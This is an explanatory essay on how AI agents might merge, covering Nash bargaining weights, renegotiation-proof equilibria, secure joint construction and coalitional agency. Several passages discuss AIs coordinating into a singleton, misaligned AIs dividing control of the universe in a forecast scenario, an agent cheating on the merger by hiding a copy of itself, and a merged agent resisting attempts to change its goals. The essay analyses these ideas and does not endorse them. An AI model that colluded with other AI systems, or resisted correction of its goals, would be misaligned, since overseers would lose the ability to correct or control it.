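# Renegotiation after AI agents merge, and the loss of the disagreement point

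## What do two AI agents agree to when they merge?

In a merger of AI agents, two or more agents with different goals, called the founding agents, hand their resources to a single merged agent, which they build or modify to pursue a compromise between those goals. Nobody has carried out such a merger, and the idea comes from speculation about AI systems much more capable than people. Most of the tools for analysing it come from economics, which has long studied what two parties with conflicting interests will settle for.

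We can expect agents to settle because fighting is wasteful. Tomasik argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents with differing values that compete for power may each do better in expectation by compromising than by fighting when the winner takes everything. Most compromises leave the parties in existence. For example, two states that sign a treaty can each watch the other and withdraw if the treaty goes bad. In a merger, the founding agents write the compromise into a successor's goal and give up the means of acting separately. That removes many opportunities for cheating, but makes it unclear whether anyone could change the terms later.

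The terms of the merger are a few numbers, called weights, that set how much each founding agent's goal counts for the merged agent. The founding agents settle the weights by bargaining, and what each can get depends on what it could have had alone.

### Why merge rather than trade?

The proposal goes back to Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Dai first considered two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on more agency costs, the costs of getting managers and staff to pursue the owners' goals rather than their own.

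Dai described a merger in which two AIs create a third and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. The new AI tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions (numerical scores of how much an agent wants each outcome). Trade between AIs would carry the same transaction costs as trade between firms, but a merged agent would not have the perpetual agency costs of a merged firm, because its only aim would be the one its founders gave it. The founders would have to verify once, while building the new AI, that it will in fact try to maximise the agreed function. After that there would be no contract to enforce, since only one party would be left.

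The whole argument depends on this single check. Dai thought it "seems much easier" than verifying what source code an existing AI is running, but did not elaborate. The claim is plausible because an existing agent could show its counterpart a doctored copy of itself, whereas both founding agents can watch a new one being built piece by piece. In one such procedure, secure joint construction, the founding agents build the successor under one another's watch, then shut down and hand over their resources. However, nobody has yet verified the goals of a machine more capable than the people checking it, and present AI systems do not contain a utility function that one could read off and average.

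Dai concluded that, if the analysis is correct, any society of AIs may merge voluntarily into a singleton, one agent that controls everything and maximises a weighted average of all the original utility functions. He also considered minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves. A group of them could agree that each member will rewrite itself to maximise the same combined function, with a trusted third party to verify and enforce the change. This process might stop at two groups, because no third party would remain. But two months later, in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), he pointed out that agents may be willing to merge only into an agent that is irrational under standard decision theory.

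In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai restated the idea as likely and drew two consequences for AI safety. First, machines that keep the peace by merging their utility functions would not need laws among themselves. This would undermine the economist Robin Hanson's argument that humans could live comfortably among far more capable machines as long as the machines used the same laws with each other as with us. Second, an AI that lets humans shut it down or alter it seemingly could not merge with one that lacks this property, and so might lose out to rivals that combine freely.

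The arrangement has since become known as a values handshake, which LessWrong's *Values handshakes*, a wiki entry on a discussion site about rationality and AI, defines as a proposed form of trade between superintelligences. Its example comes from a blog post by Scott Alexander, published on April Fool's Day according to Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*. Humans have made an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in Andromeda have made one whose goal is thumbtacks, and the two AIs meet midway between them. War would use up resources on both sides, leave even the winner vulnerable to a third party, and might provoke the loser into destroying everything. It would also be rather pointless if both can predict who would win. In the passage that LessWrong quotes, the odds are 60 to 40 for the paperclip AI, and both rewrite themselves into a successor they have agreed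 on, whose goal is a 60-40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. Compared with a treaty that divides the universe, this lets them use each resource for whichever product it suits better, without having to trade, and lets them deal with outsiders as one.

The idea still circulates, but only as fiction. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, three rival AIs agree to divide outer space and jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the division. The three continue to exist, so this is not a full merger. Their shares reflect their bargaining strength. One misaligned AI gets half because it has more computing power and the trust of a stronger government than the other misaligned AI, which gets a quarter. The third AI, which serves the United States and its allies, would probably win an all-out conflict,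 but it accepts a quarter because it dreads the destruction and prefers a small, certain share to risking everything. The AIs are only fairly sure that they have built the deal into Consensus-1's goals.

### What the agents bargain over

Both stories rely on the intuition that stronger parties get more. John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) formalised this intuition for two idealised parties who are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences.

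Nash described each party by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes that party prefers. The function also covers gambles, so an even chance of an outcome worth 0 or one worth 1 is worth 0.5. The scale is arbitrary, since multiplying all of a party's numbers by ten, or adding five to each, does not change the preferences they describe. A utility of 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B therefore does not show that A is better off, and a theory of bargaining should give an answer that does not depend on the scale chosen for each party.

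Every possible deal gives a utility to A and a utility to B, so it can be plotted as a point on a graph. These points form the feasible set. Nash assumed that the set is bounded and that it is convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Convexity is reasonable because agents can reach the point halfway between two deals by tossing a coin to choose between them. The Pareto frontier is the part of the set's edge where neither agent can gain without the other losing. Two sensible bargainers will settle on a point on the frontier, but they disagree about which one.

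The disagreement point is the pair of utilities (dA, dB) that the agents get if bargaining fails. An agent's outside option is what it can secure by leaving the bargain. In simple cases the disagreement point consists of the two outside options, but choosing it can require care. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) studies two models in which bargainers take turns making offers. In one model they want to agree quickly because they dislike delay, and in the other because the talks may break down. As the dislike of delay or the risk of breakdown becomes negligible, the outcome approaches the Nash solution, "with the proper disagreement point chosen".

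Nash asked what conditions a reasonable settlement should meet. It should lie on the frontier. If the situation is symmetrical between the agents, it should give them equal utilities. And if the agents would settle on some deal out of a large set of options, they should settle on the same deal when some of the other options disappear. Together with the requirement that units make no difference, these conditions leave exactly one outcome, the Nash bargaining solution. It is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the two gains over disagreement:

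(uA − dA)(uB − dB)

Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, later proved that replacing the condition about the frontier with a condition of individual rationality gives the same result. Individual rationality means roughly that nobody accepts a deal unless it leaves them better off than disagreement would. Nash's theory therefore depends heavily on the disagreement point.

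Nash's 1950 model assumes that neither party can affect the other's welfare without the other's consent, which is false if either AI can start a war. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the model to situations in which threats play a role. Sákovics and a co-author went further by letting the way the parties would fight out a disagreement determine the agreement they reach. What follows requires only that some disagreement point exists and that both founding agents know it.

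### How the outside options get into the weights

Nash's solution is a point on a graph, but a merged agent needs a goal to pursue. Dai proposed that it maximise a weighted sum of the two agents' utilities, wA·uA + wB·uB, called the compromise utility function. If the feasible set is convex, every point on its Pareto frontier maximises some weighted sum of this kind. This is because a straight line can be drawn through any frontier point so that the whole set lies on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights. The weighted sum is constant along the line and increases only as the line moves outwards, away from the set, so no feasible point scores higher than the frontier point.

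For the Nash solution one can say which weights they are, and Nash's own proof contains the answer. Write gA and gB for what the agents gain over disagreement at the solution. Now measure A's gain from any other deal as a fraction of gA, and B's as a fraction of gB. In these units the solution is the point (1, 1), and the product of the gains there is 1. Suppose that some feasible deal had gains adding up to more than 2, say 1 + s and 1 + t with s + t above zero. By convexity the agents could also move a small fraction e of the way towards it. The product of their gains would then be

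(1 + es)(1 + et) = 1 + e(s + t) + e²st

which exceeds 1 when e is small enough. But 1 was the largest product available, so no such deal exists. The solution therefore maximises the sum of the rescaled gains, (uA − dA)/gA + (uB − dB)/gB. The terms dA/gA and dB/gB are constants and make no difference to which deal comes out on top. Without them the sum is uA/gA + uB/gB, and the weights are one over each agent's gain:

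wA/wB = (uB − dB)/(uA − dA)

with the utilities taken at the solution. The agent that gains less from the merger gets the larger weight. This looks odd until one remembers that a good outside option is what makes an agent's gain small. Salamanca Lugo, in *A Note on the Free Disposal Assumption and the Egalitarian Solutions*, states the same result in a form that is easier to remember, and credits it to John Harsanyi and Roger Myerson: the Nash solution is the one efficient outcome for which some set of weights makes the weighted gains equal and the weighted total as large as possible at the same time.

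Nash's illustration shows what a weighted-sum maximiser would do. Bill and Jack own nine objects between them and have no money. Bill values his book at 2, for example, and Jack values it at 4, while Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. In Nash's solution Bill gives up his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the formula gives weights in the ratio 5 to 12. Imagine now an agent that has never heard of the bargain and simply hands each object to whichever of the two values it more, after multiplying Bill's numbers by 5 and Jack's by 12. The book scores 10 for Bill and 48 for Jack, so Jack gets it; the pen scores 50 for Bill and 12 for Jack, so Bill gets it. When the agent has gone through all nine objects it has reproduced Nash's deal exactly. (Any ratio between 1 to 3 and 1 to 2 would have done so, because the solution sits at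 a corner of the feasible set, where several lines fit.)

Weights are easy to confuse with shares. In the paperclip story, suppose that each unit of matter makes either one paperclip or one thumbtack, and that each AI values its product in proportion to the amount. A successor that maximised 0.6 times the paperclips plus 0.4 times the thumbtacks would make only paperclips. If war would burn a tenth of the universe, however, the disagreement point is (0.54, 0.36), and Nash's solution is a 59/41 split with equal weights. With equal weights and a straight frontier, the merged agent is indifferent between splits, so the founding agents would have to specify the 59/41 division separately. Weights alone can select a split that gives both agents something only if the frontier curves, as it does when each agent values additional resources less and less.

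### A worked example

Two agents, A and B, have one unit of resource to divide. A gets x and B gets 1 − x. Both have diminishing returns, with utilities uA = √x and uB = √(1 − x). Rachmilevitch used the same kind of set-up in a 2023 article on whether the Nash solution leans towards the greatest total utility or towards equality, but in his version neither player gets anything without an agreement. Here A could secure a utility of 0.3 alone, as much as it would get from 9% of the resource, while B could secure nothing, so the disagreement point is (0.3, 0).

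The Nash solution maximises (uA − 0.3)·uB. An even split gives a product of 0.288 and a 70/30 split gives 0.294, so the best division lies somewhere between them. To find it exactly, note that the two shares add up to one, so that uA² + uB² = 1 and the frontier is a quarter circle. Setting the derivative of the product along the circle to zero gives

2uA² − 0.3uA − 1 = 0

The positive root is uA ≈ 0.786, which makes uB ≈ 0.618. Squaring these gives A about 62% of the resource and B about 38%. The Nash product is 0.300.

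A gains 0.486 over disagreement and B gains 0.618. The ratio wA/wB is therefore 0.618/0.486, or about 1.27, and if the weights are to add up to one, A's is 0.56 and B's is 0.44. The merged agent maximises

0.56√x + 0.44√(1 − x)

and this function has its peak at x ≈ 0.62, as it should. Salamanca Lugo's condition holds as well, since 0.56 times A's gain and 0.44 times B's both come to 0.272.

If A could achieve as little alone as B, the problem would have been symmetrical, and the two would have split the resource evenly, with weights of one half each. A never uses its fallback, which is worth 9% of the resource, but having it brings A an additional 12%.

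How much A's outside option brings it depends on the bargaining rule. Under the egalitarian rule, which Salamanca Lugo attributes to Ehud Kalai and which equalises the agents' gains in their original units, A would get about 71% of the resource and a weight of 0.61. A rule that maximised the unweighted total would split the resource evenly and ignore the outside option. Both of these rules depend on the units used to express the utilities, which is a good reason to prefer Nash's rule but doesn't prove that superintelligent bargainers would use it. Under either Nash's rule or Kalai's, A's outside option affects the merged agent's goal.

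A's disagreement payoff of 0.3 helped set the weights in the merged agent's formula, 0.56 for A and 0.44 for B, but it doesn't appear in the formula itself. A could claim the larger weight because of what it could do with its own resources, and it handed those resources over when the agents merged. If A somehow left afterward, it would leave with nothing, just like B. Renegotiating the weights would require a disagreement point, and the old one describes a choice A can no longer make.

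## What makes an agreement renegotiation-proof?

Agents that stay separate can cooperate without an outside enforcer if each expects to lose more from the other's retaliation than it would gain by cheating. But they can also renegotiate the retaliation. If carrying out a threat would hurt both sides, both will want to drop it when the time comes, so the threat won't deter cheating. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) examines how much cooperation remains possible between two players who can renegotiate after every round.

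### A threat that both sides would rather drop

Their simplest example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and the table gives player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 0. In Farrell and Maskin's model, the players repeat the game forever. They value a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient players.

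Suppose the players agree to cooperate until someone defects, and to defect forever after that. A cheater gets 3 instead of 2 in the current round, a gain of 1, and then 0 instead of 2 in every later round. The later losses add up to

2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ/(1 − δ)

which is at least 1 when δ is at least 1/3. Players that patient would not cheat if they believed the threat.

By the usual standard, the players should believe the threat. The agreement is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so no player can gain by changing only its own strategy at any point in the game, including points reached only after someone cheats. The best reply to an opponent who will defect forever is to defect too, so neither player would abandon the punishment alone. But after someone cheats, they would agree to abandon it together, because they get 2 each per round if they forgive and 0 each if they carry out the threat.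 The cheater can suggest overlooking it this once, and the victim would only lose by refusing. A player who foresees this expects 3 now and 2 in every later round, and therefore cheats.

The chance to make a better deal later can thus leave both players worse off from the start. Ray's lecture notes, *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (2006), show this with a two-round game. The best outcome gives each player 4, but a player can get 5 by cheating. Neither player would deviate alone from two other outcomes, one giving 3 each and the other 1 each. The players could plan to take the 4s in the first round, followed by the 3s if both complied and the 1s if somebody cheated. Cheating would then gain a player 1 in the first round and lose 2 in the second, so reasonably patient players would comply. But if they can talk again before the second round, they will choose the 3s over the 1s whatever has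 happened, so the plan no longer deters cheating and they can't get the 4s in the first round.

### Weak and strong renegotiation-proofness

Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium of a repeated game weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is strictly better for every player than another. A continuation is the equilibrium's plan for the rest of the game after a given history of play. Players who have agreed on an equilibrium regard all of its continuations as possible ways to play, so if they are about to start one that pays (0, 0) while another pays (2, 2), they will switch. Cooperation backed by permanent defection is not weakly renegotiation-proof, because after a defection every player would do better by returning to cooperation.

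Under this definition, the players' next steps can still depend on past behavior. Otherwise no threat would ever work, because what a cheater has already gained is sunk. Past cheating can move the players from one continuation to another as long as at least one of them is no worse off, but it cannot keep them on a plan when another available plan is better for both. B. Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray independently proposed the same definition in 1989 and called it internal consistency.

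The condition is weak because it compares an equilibrium's continuations only with each other. Two players who defect in every round, whatever happens, satisfy it because all their continuations are the same. Farrell and Maskin therefore also defined a strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. This is a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium in which no continuation is strictly worse for every player than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Permanent defection fails this test if the players are patient enough to sustain something better for both.

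Strong renegotiation-proofness may be too strict. Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, note that the tempting alternative might itself be renegotiated, in which case the players would have little reason to switch to it. In some games no equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof. Bernheim and Ray addressed this by accepting a set of equilibria if it dominates, directly or through a chain of other sets, every set that dominates it. Such a set always exists. But the players must then turn down a deal they both prefer because it might not last, and Farrell and Maskin thought this reasoning might not convince them.

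### Penance

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can survive renegotiation if the victim gains from the punishment. If player 1 cheats, then in the next round player 1 cooperates while player 2 defects, so player 1 gets −1 and player 2 gets 3. Both then go back to cooperating. If player 1 refuses to cooperate in the punishment round, the punishment starts again in the following round. When player 2 cheats, the roles are reversed.

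Cheating still gains 1 in the current round. In the next round the cheater gets −1 instead of 2, which is a loss of 3, worth 3δ when seen from the round before. The penance therefore deters cheating when

3δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3

The cheater must also be willing to carry out the penance. Defecting during the penance round yields 0 instead of −1, again a gain of 1, but it postpones the penance by a round and so reduces the cheater's payoff by another 3δ, which gives the same threshold.

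If the cheater asks for forgiveness, player 2 refuses, because punishing yields 3 and then 2 in every later round, while forgiving yields 2 from the start. With δ = 0.9, the penance and what follows average 1.7 per round for the cheater and 2.1 for player 2, compared with 2 each if they had kept cooperating. The cheater would like to renegotiate and player 2 would not, which is all that weak renegotiation-proofness requires.

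This equilibrium is also strongly renegotiation-proof. The outcome (−1, 3) is bad for player 1, but it lies on the Pareto frontier, as does every mixture of it with (2, 2). So even partway through the punishment, no other deal could make both players better off.

These players need the same patience, δ of at least 1/3, whether or not they can renegotiate the agreement. Eric van Damme had already shown this for the prisoner's dilemma. In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), a short reply to him, Farrell and Maskin acknowledge that his result contradicts a claim in early notes for their work. The prisoner's dilemma is unusually favourable, though, because one action by the victim both hurts the cheater and gives the victim a higher payoff than cooperation does.

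### The general condition

Farrell and Maskin's Theorem 1 extends the idea to other two-player games. Suppose the players want average payoffs of v1 and v2 per round, each higher than the minimax payoff, the lowest level to which one player can hold the other down. To punish player 1 they need a pair of actions, P, with one action for each of them. Write g2(P) for what player 2 earns when both play their parts, and c1(P) for the most that player 1 could earn by cheating while player 2 sticks to P. To punish player 2 they need another pair, Q. The payoffs (v1, v2) are weakly renegotiation-proof for all δ close enough to 1 if such pairs exist with

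c1(P) < v1 and g2(P) ≥ v2

c2(Q) < v2 and g1(Q) ≥ v1

The inequalities on the left ensure that the punishment hurts even a player who resists it. Those on the right ensure that the punisher earns at least as much as under cooperation and so has no reason to call it off. In the prisoner's dilemma, P has player 1 cooperating and player 2 defecting. Player 1 can get at most 0 by resisting, which is less than the cooperative payoff of 2, while player 2 earns 3, which is more. The same punishment supports every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives both players more than 0.

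To see why the conditions are enough, suppose the players respond to cheating by playing P for some number of rounds and then returning to normal play. Player 1's average payoff starts below v1 and rises back to it, while player 2's starts at v2 or higher and ends at v2. So the players never both prefer a different stage to the current one.

The conditions are also almost necessary. If (v1, v2) is weakly renegotiation-proof for some discount factor, there are pairs P and Q that satisfy the conditions with "less than" relaxed to "at most". The main step is to consider the continuation that is worst for player 1. If it were also worse for player 2 than the original plan, both would prefer to return to that plan, so player 2 must get at least v2 in that continuation.

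Farrell and Maskin's published proof contained a mistake that went uncorrected for almost thirty years. Players can reach some average payoffs only by switching between different actions over time, and the proof has to arrange the switches so that no stage is better for both players than another. One step assumes that two players who randomise independently can reach a payoff that actually requires a shared coin toss. *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (Günther, 2017) gives a game with two actions per player in which this step fails, and argues that a different proof establishes the theorem unchanged. The journal version, *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019), proves the result only under slightly more demanding conditions. According to *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2026), the change is that at least one of the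 two "at least" inequalities must be strict. The result for the prisoner's dilemma is unaffected, because 3 is strictly more than 2 and the players can reach (2, 2) by cooperating in every round.

### Games in which punishing does not pay

In other games the punisher has to give something up, and renegotiation then limits what the players can agree on. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms that make the same product at no cost and sell it at a price of 2 minus their total output. If they collude, they produce 1 unit between them and earn a joint profit of 1. Without renegotiation, patient firms could sustain any split of this profit that gives each firm something.

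Suppose two firms collude and split a profit of 1, with 0.05 going to firm 1 and 0.95 to firm 2. If firm 2 produces q, the most that firm 1 can earn is (2 − q)²/4, so to punish firm 1 by pushing its profit below 0.05, firm 2 has to produce more than 1.55. Firm 2 then earns no more than 0.69, even if firm 1 sells nothing. It would do better to forgive firm 1 and go back to earning 0.95, so the threat isn't credible. The split becomes sustainable only when each firm gets more than 1/9 of the profit. If firm 1 gets exactly 1/9, firm 2 would have to produce 4/3 to punish it and would earn 8/9, the same as it earns by colluding.

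The strong version of the test narrows the range further, to splits that give each firm more than a quarter of the profit. Very lopsided agreements fail because only a ruinous price war would hurt a firm that has so little to lose. When firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities, each needs almost a third of the profit to pass the weak test, and no agreement passes the strong test if the firms are patient.

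Requiring an agreement to be renegotiation-proof can rule out cooperation entirely. In Farrell and Maskin's version of stone-scissors-paper, the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, and both get 0 if they choose the same thing. Playing at random yields 1/3 each on average, while taking turns to win would yield 1/2 each. However, whatever player 2 does to punish player 1, player 1 has a reply that earns at least as much as player 2 is earning. In any weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium, player 1's payoff must therefore be at least as high as player 2's, and the same argument applies in reverse, so every continuation gives the two players equal payoffs. Since no continuation may be better for both players than another, all continuations must give the same payoffs. Cheating then has no effect on a player's future payoff, so the players can't sustain turn-taking and get only 1/3 each on average.

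Slightly changing the payoffs in stone-scissors-paper is enough to restore an efficient, weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) proves that almost every two-player game with finitely many actions has such an equilibrium when the players are patient. However, the result guarantees only that some efficient agreement survives, which may not be the one the players intended.

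Ray's notes describe a lender and a borrower whose cooperation builds up and collapses as the game gets longer. The lender deters default by threatening to fund only the less profitable of two projects in future. It earns the same interest on either project, so it gains nothing by relenting. When more rounds remain, the borrower has more to lose, so the threat can support a larger loan. Eventually the loan is too big for the less profitable project, and only one renegotiation-proof outcome is left. In a game one round longer, the lender therefore has nothing to threaten the borrower with, and the first loan falls back to its smallest size. The cycle repeats in longer games.

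Kivinen and Kuzmics recently applied Theorem 1 to advice. In every round, a politician faces a new decision and depends on an official who knows the facts but wants somewhat different policies. Ideally for the politician, the official would tell the truth and the politician would use it entirely for their own ends. A threat never to listen again after a lie isn't credible, because ignoring the official hurts the politician too, so the two would make up. Kivinen and Kuzmics prove that, given even a small conflict of interest and a different best policy for each state of the facts, every weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium leaves the politician short of the ideal by at least a fixed amount, however patient the two are. Any punishment that gave the politician close to the ideal would require the official to tell something close to the truth and the politician to act on it, but the official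 would then gain by lying. The politician has to compromise, for example by sometimes choosing policies that the official likes. In one of their models, the more biased the official is, the less the politician can get.

Money makes punishment easier, because a fine takes from the cheater and gives to the victim. Baliga and Evans show that if the players can pay each other, have enough wealth and are patient enough, strongly renegotiation-proof equilibria exist, and all of them come close to efficiency as the players become more patient. But a cheater can refuse to pay a fine, so the players still need some costly way of hurting one who refuses.

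### What happens when someone proposes a new deal?

Everything so far assumes that players switch to another continuation whenever both prefer it, without anyone making or refusing an offer. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2014) adds these steps. After each round, one player may get the chance to propose a new plan for the rest of the game, which the other accepts or refuses. The players carry out an accepted plan if it is itself an equilibrium.

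A refusal can now have consequences, and this can sustain punishments that hurt both players. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma are in a punishment phase worth 0.5 to each, and player 1 considers proposing a return to cooperation, worth 2 to each. Under their shared convention, refusing such an offer leads to a continuation that rewards the refuser at the proposer's expense, paying 0.2 to player 1 and 2.6 to player 2. Player 2 would refuse, because 2.6 is more than 2. Player 1 foresees that its payoff would drop from 0.5 to 0.2 and never makes the offer, so the punishment continues even though both players would prefer cooperation.

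Safronov and Strulovici compare this to rewarding someone who reports a bribe. They also work out which payoffs such conventions can sustain when the players are patient and have frequent chances to make proposals. Each player must get more than its minimax payoff and more than it would get at the other player's favourite outcome. This allows any feasible payoffs above 0 in the prisoner's dilemma and above 1/3 in stone-scissors-paper, so in the latter the players could take turns to win after all. If both players have the same favourite outcome, only that outcome survives, because no better outcome is available to reward a player for refusing it.

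This challenges the usual view of weak renegotiation-proofness as a minimum standard. Kivinen and Kuzmics rely on that view when they argue that their negative result carries over to any stricter definition, while Safronov and Strulovici's model admits equilibria that the weak test rules out. Much depends on whether two parties would punish one of them for proposing something better for both. That seems plausible where a wider community upholds the convention of punishing such proposals, and less so where the two are alone and can agree to forget it. Safronov and Strulovici reply that a plea to forget the convention is just another proposal, which the other player can gain by refusing. In a later paper, *Contestable Norms* (2018), they find that agents may remain stuck with an inefficient norm even when they can challenge it as often as they like.

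### What the players must be able to do

In all of these models, the players enforce an agreement through their own future behaviour rather than through a court. They remain separate, act in every round and see what the other has done. Farrell and Maskin also assume that each player can observe the probabilities the other used to randomise, though Kivinen and Kuzmics found that Farrell and Maskin's main result holds without this assumption. Each player must also keep some means of hurting the other.

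Changing an agreement requires every player's consent. In Farrell and Maskin's model, an agreement has no force once both players have abandoned it, but neither can abandon it for the other. They contrast this with work by Peter DeMarzo, in which any player can insist at any time on returning to the original plan, so a new deal lasts only while it benefits everyone. They also doubt that their definitions suit games with three or more players, where some players could make a deal among themselves.

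In the penance example, player 1 must still be able to cooperate at a loss, and player 2 must be free to defect. Founding agents that have shut down and handed over their resources can do neither, so it is not obvious how the definition would apply to the merged agent they leave behind.

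## Who is left to ask for new terms after a merger?

Renegotiation needs somebody who wants different terms and has some means of pressing for them. Two firms that sign a contract both still exist afterward and can object to its terms, but founding agents may not still exist after merging, depending on how they merge.

In the merger that Dai first described, both founding agents hand everything to a new agent and shut down permanently. If the new agent serves B's goal less well than B expected, B will never find out.

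Alternatively, the founding agents can rewrite themselves to maximise the same combined function and keep running, each on its own hardware. Both agents survive, but they now share a goal. The former agent A has no reason to ask for more weight on its old goal, because it has replaced that goal with the compromise. The two may still disagree about facts, but neither would gain by misleading the other. Dai treats such a group as one machine spread over several places, though a critic questioned the benefit of describing two interacting machines that way. For renegotiation, whether the machines' goals differ matters much more than how many machines there are. But each machine still holds its own resources, so an agent that only pretended to rewrite itself would keep both its old goal and the power to pursue it.

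A coalition keeps the founding agents as distinct parts of a larger agent. Each part has its own goal and some control over what the larger agent does, such as a vote, so every founding agent can still object.

Agents can also pool some of their resources and keep the rest. The three AIs that build Consensus-1 in the AI Futures Project's scenario do roughly this. They survive with their own goals and something to bargain with. However, they can change the agent they built together only if they left themselves a way to do so. Otherwise, they can renegotiate only over the resources they kept.

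### Secure joint construction

The founding agents are most clearly gone when a new agent replaces them both. The best-known proposal for doing this safely came from Tim Freeman, another contributor to the SL4 list. In his proposal, an AI, A, can prove to another AI, B, that it runs source code S by agreeing to let a new machine, A′, replace it. Both agents monitor the manufacture of A′ and see that it runs S. A then gives A′ all its resources and shuts down, so B never has to inspect A itself.

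Dai noticed that the same technology would allow a merger if B also shut down and handed over its resources, and he named the procedure secure joint construction. It has four steps:

1. The founding agents exchange proposals until they agree on a program for their successor.
2. They build a machine to run the program, and each monitors the whole process.
3. Each transfers all its resources to the new machine.
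4. Both shut down.

The founding agents must check that the machine runs the agreed program and nothing else, which they can do by watching it being built. They must also check that the program will pursue the agreed goal, and watching the construction won't tell them that. A sceptic asked Dai for a formal example with two simple programs that want to agree but can't tell this from each other's code. Dai described the steps again but gave no formal example. Verifying the goal is difficult because, by Rice's theorem, no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do. Dai's procedure avoids part of this problem, because the founding agents don't need a method that works for every program and can choose a successor whose behaviour they can prove things about. It is unknown whether a program that transparent could also be highly capable.

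Finally, each founding agent has to check that the other has handed over everything and shut down. Another sceptic pointed out that if both are supposed to shut down at the same moment, either can cheat by staying on. Handing over resources in stages might reduce the temptation. A founding agent that hid a copy of itself and some resources would keep its old goal and an outside option after the merger. Neither founding agent is left to ask for new terms if the procedure works perfectly, but one that cheated may be left if it fails.

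Secure joint construction includes no check on whether the terms were fair or whether the agents told the truth about their goals. Dai meant it to replace courts and treated bargaining as a separate problem. He also conjectured that merging allows exactly the same cooperation as letting agents read each other's source code. In the discussion that followed, two participants worked out a proof for games played once. With either technology, the agents can reach any outcome that gives each of them, on average, at least what it could have guaranteed itself alone, including outcomes that depend on a shared random draw.

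This minimum exists because an agent can refuse to take part. It protects B while B decides whether to merge, but after the merger B can no longer refuse.

### Why nobody inside the merged agent objects

A merged agent that maximises a weighted sum of its founders' goals cares about both goals, but it doesn't contain anything like a representative of each founder. The merged agent from the earlier example divides a resource by maximising 0.56√x + 0.44√(1 − x), which gives about 62% to A's goal and 38% to B's. Suppose somebody suggests that it switch to equal weights and so split the resource evenly.

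B's utility would rise from 0.618 to 0.707, and A's would fall from 0.786 to 0.707. The merged agent evaluates this change with its current weights, so B's gain counts for 0.44 × 0.089, or about 0.039, and A's loss counts for 0.56 × 0.079, or about 0.044. The loss is larger, so the agent rejects the suggestion. It would also reject any other weights that led to a different division, because it has already chosen the division that scores highest under its current weights.

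B's utility is one of the quantities that the merged agent adds up, not a second decision-maker that would like its weight to be 0.5. While B existed, it could compare 38% of the resource with 50% and prefer 50%. The merged agent instead compares the totals for both goals and prefers the 62/38 division.

The merged agent would also resist outside attempts to change its weights. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that most agents have a reason to preserve their goals, whatever those goals are, because an agent whose goals change will stop working towards its current ones. *Coalitional agency*, a post by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, adds that an agent that did change its goals would never want to change them back. Preserving its goals therefore makes a merged agent reliable but also unreceptive to a founding agent's later regrets.

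But a fixed formula may not settle what the merged agent should do, because its concepts can break down as the agent learns more. *Coalitional agency* gives the example of a medieval believer whose main goal is to get their soul into heaven, and who then becomes intelligent enough to realise that souls don't exist. The believer could drop the goal or replace it with a reasonable adaptation, such as avoiding torture while alive.

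Suppose A had been this believer when it merged with B. On learning that there are no souls, the merged agent could decide that nothing it does affects A's part of the sum any more, and devote all its resources to B's goal. Or it could adopt the adaptation and keep giving A's goal its weight of 0.56. The weights alone don't determine which to choose, and A, which would have argued strongly for the adaptation, is no longer there to do so. Unless the founding agents wrote down how to handle such cases, the merged agent's choice will depend on how its builders happened to design it to revise its concepts.

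### Keeping the parts separate

Ngo's alternative, which he calls coalitional agency, keeps the parties in existence inside the larger agent. He applies it to single minds as well as to groups. *Coalitional agency* treats an agent's goals as subagents that understand their situation and look after their own interests. These subagents bargain with the agent's general drive toward simpler, more systematic goals. Outside pressures affect the strength of each subagent's position but don't dictate the result. A subagent that secured influence early can keep it even after others have become much more intelligent, in the way that childhood ambitions still affect what an adult does. The post also compares such agents to the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has had to balance their rights against the advantages of central power ever since.

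In 2025 Ngo described how the parts of a coalition might agree on a procedure for making decisions instead of a fixed formula for outcomes. Ideally, none of them could gain by lying under that procedure. An example is dividing a cake by letting one person cut it and the other choose a piece. The parts could also each take sole charge of one kind of decision, hold votes, or pick a part at random to decide. In a more elaborate version, they bet on matters of fact in a prediction market, bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on values. Such procedures still work when the coalition meets a problem that nobody foresaw. In the case of the believer, A would still have its vote when the merged agent found out about souls.

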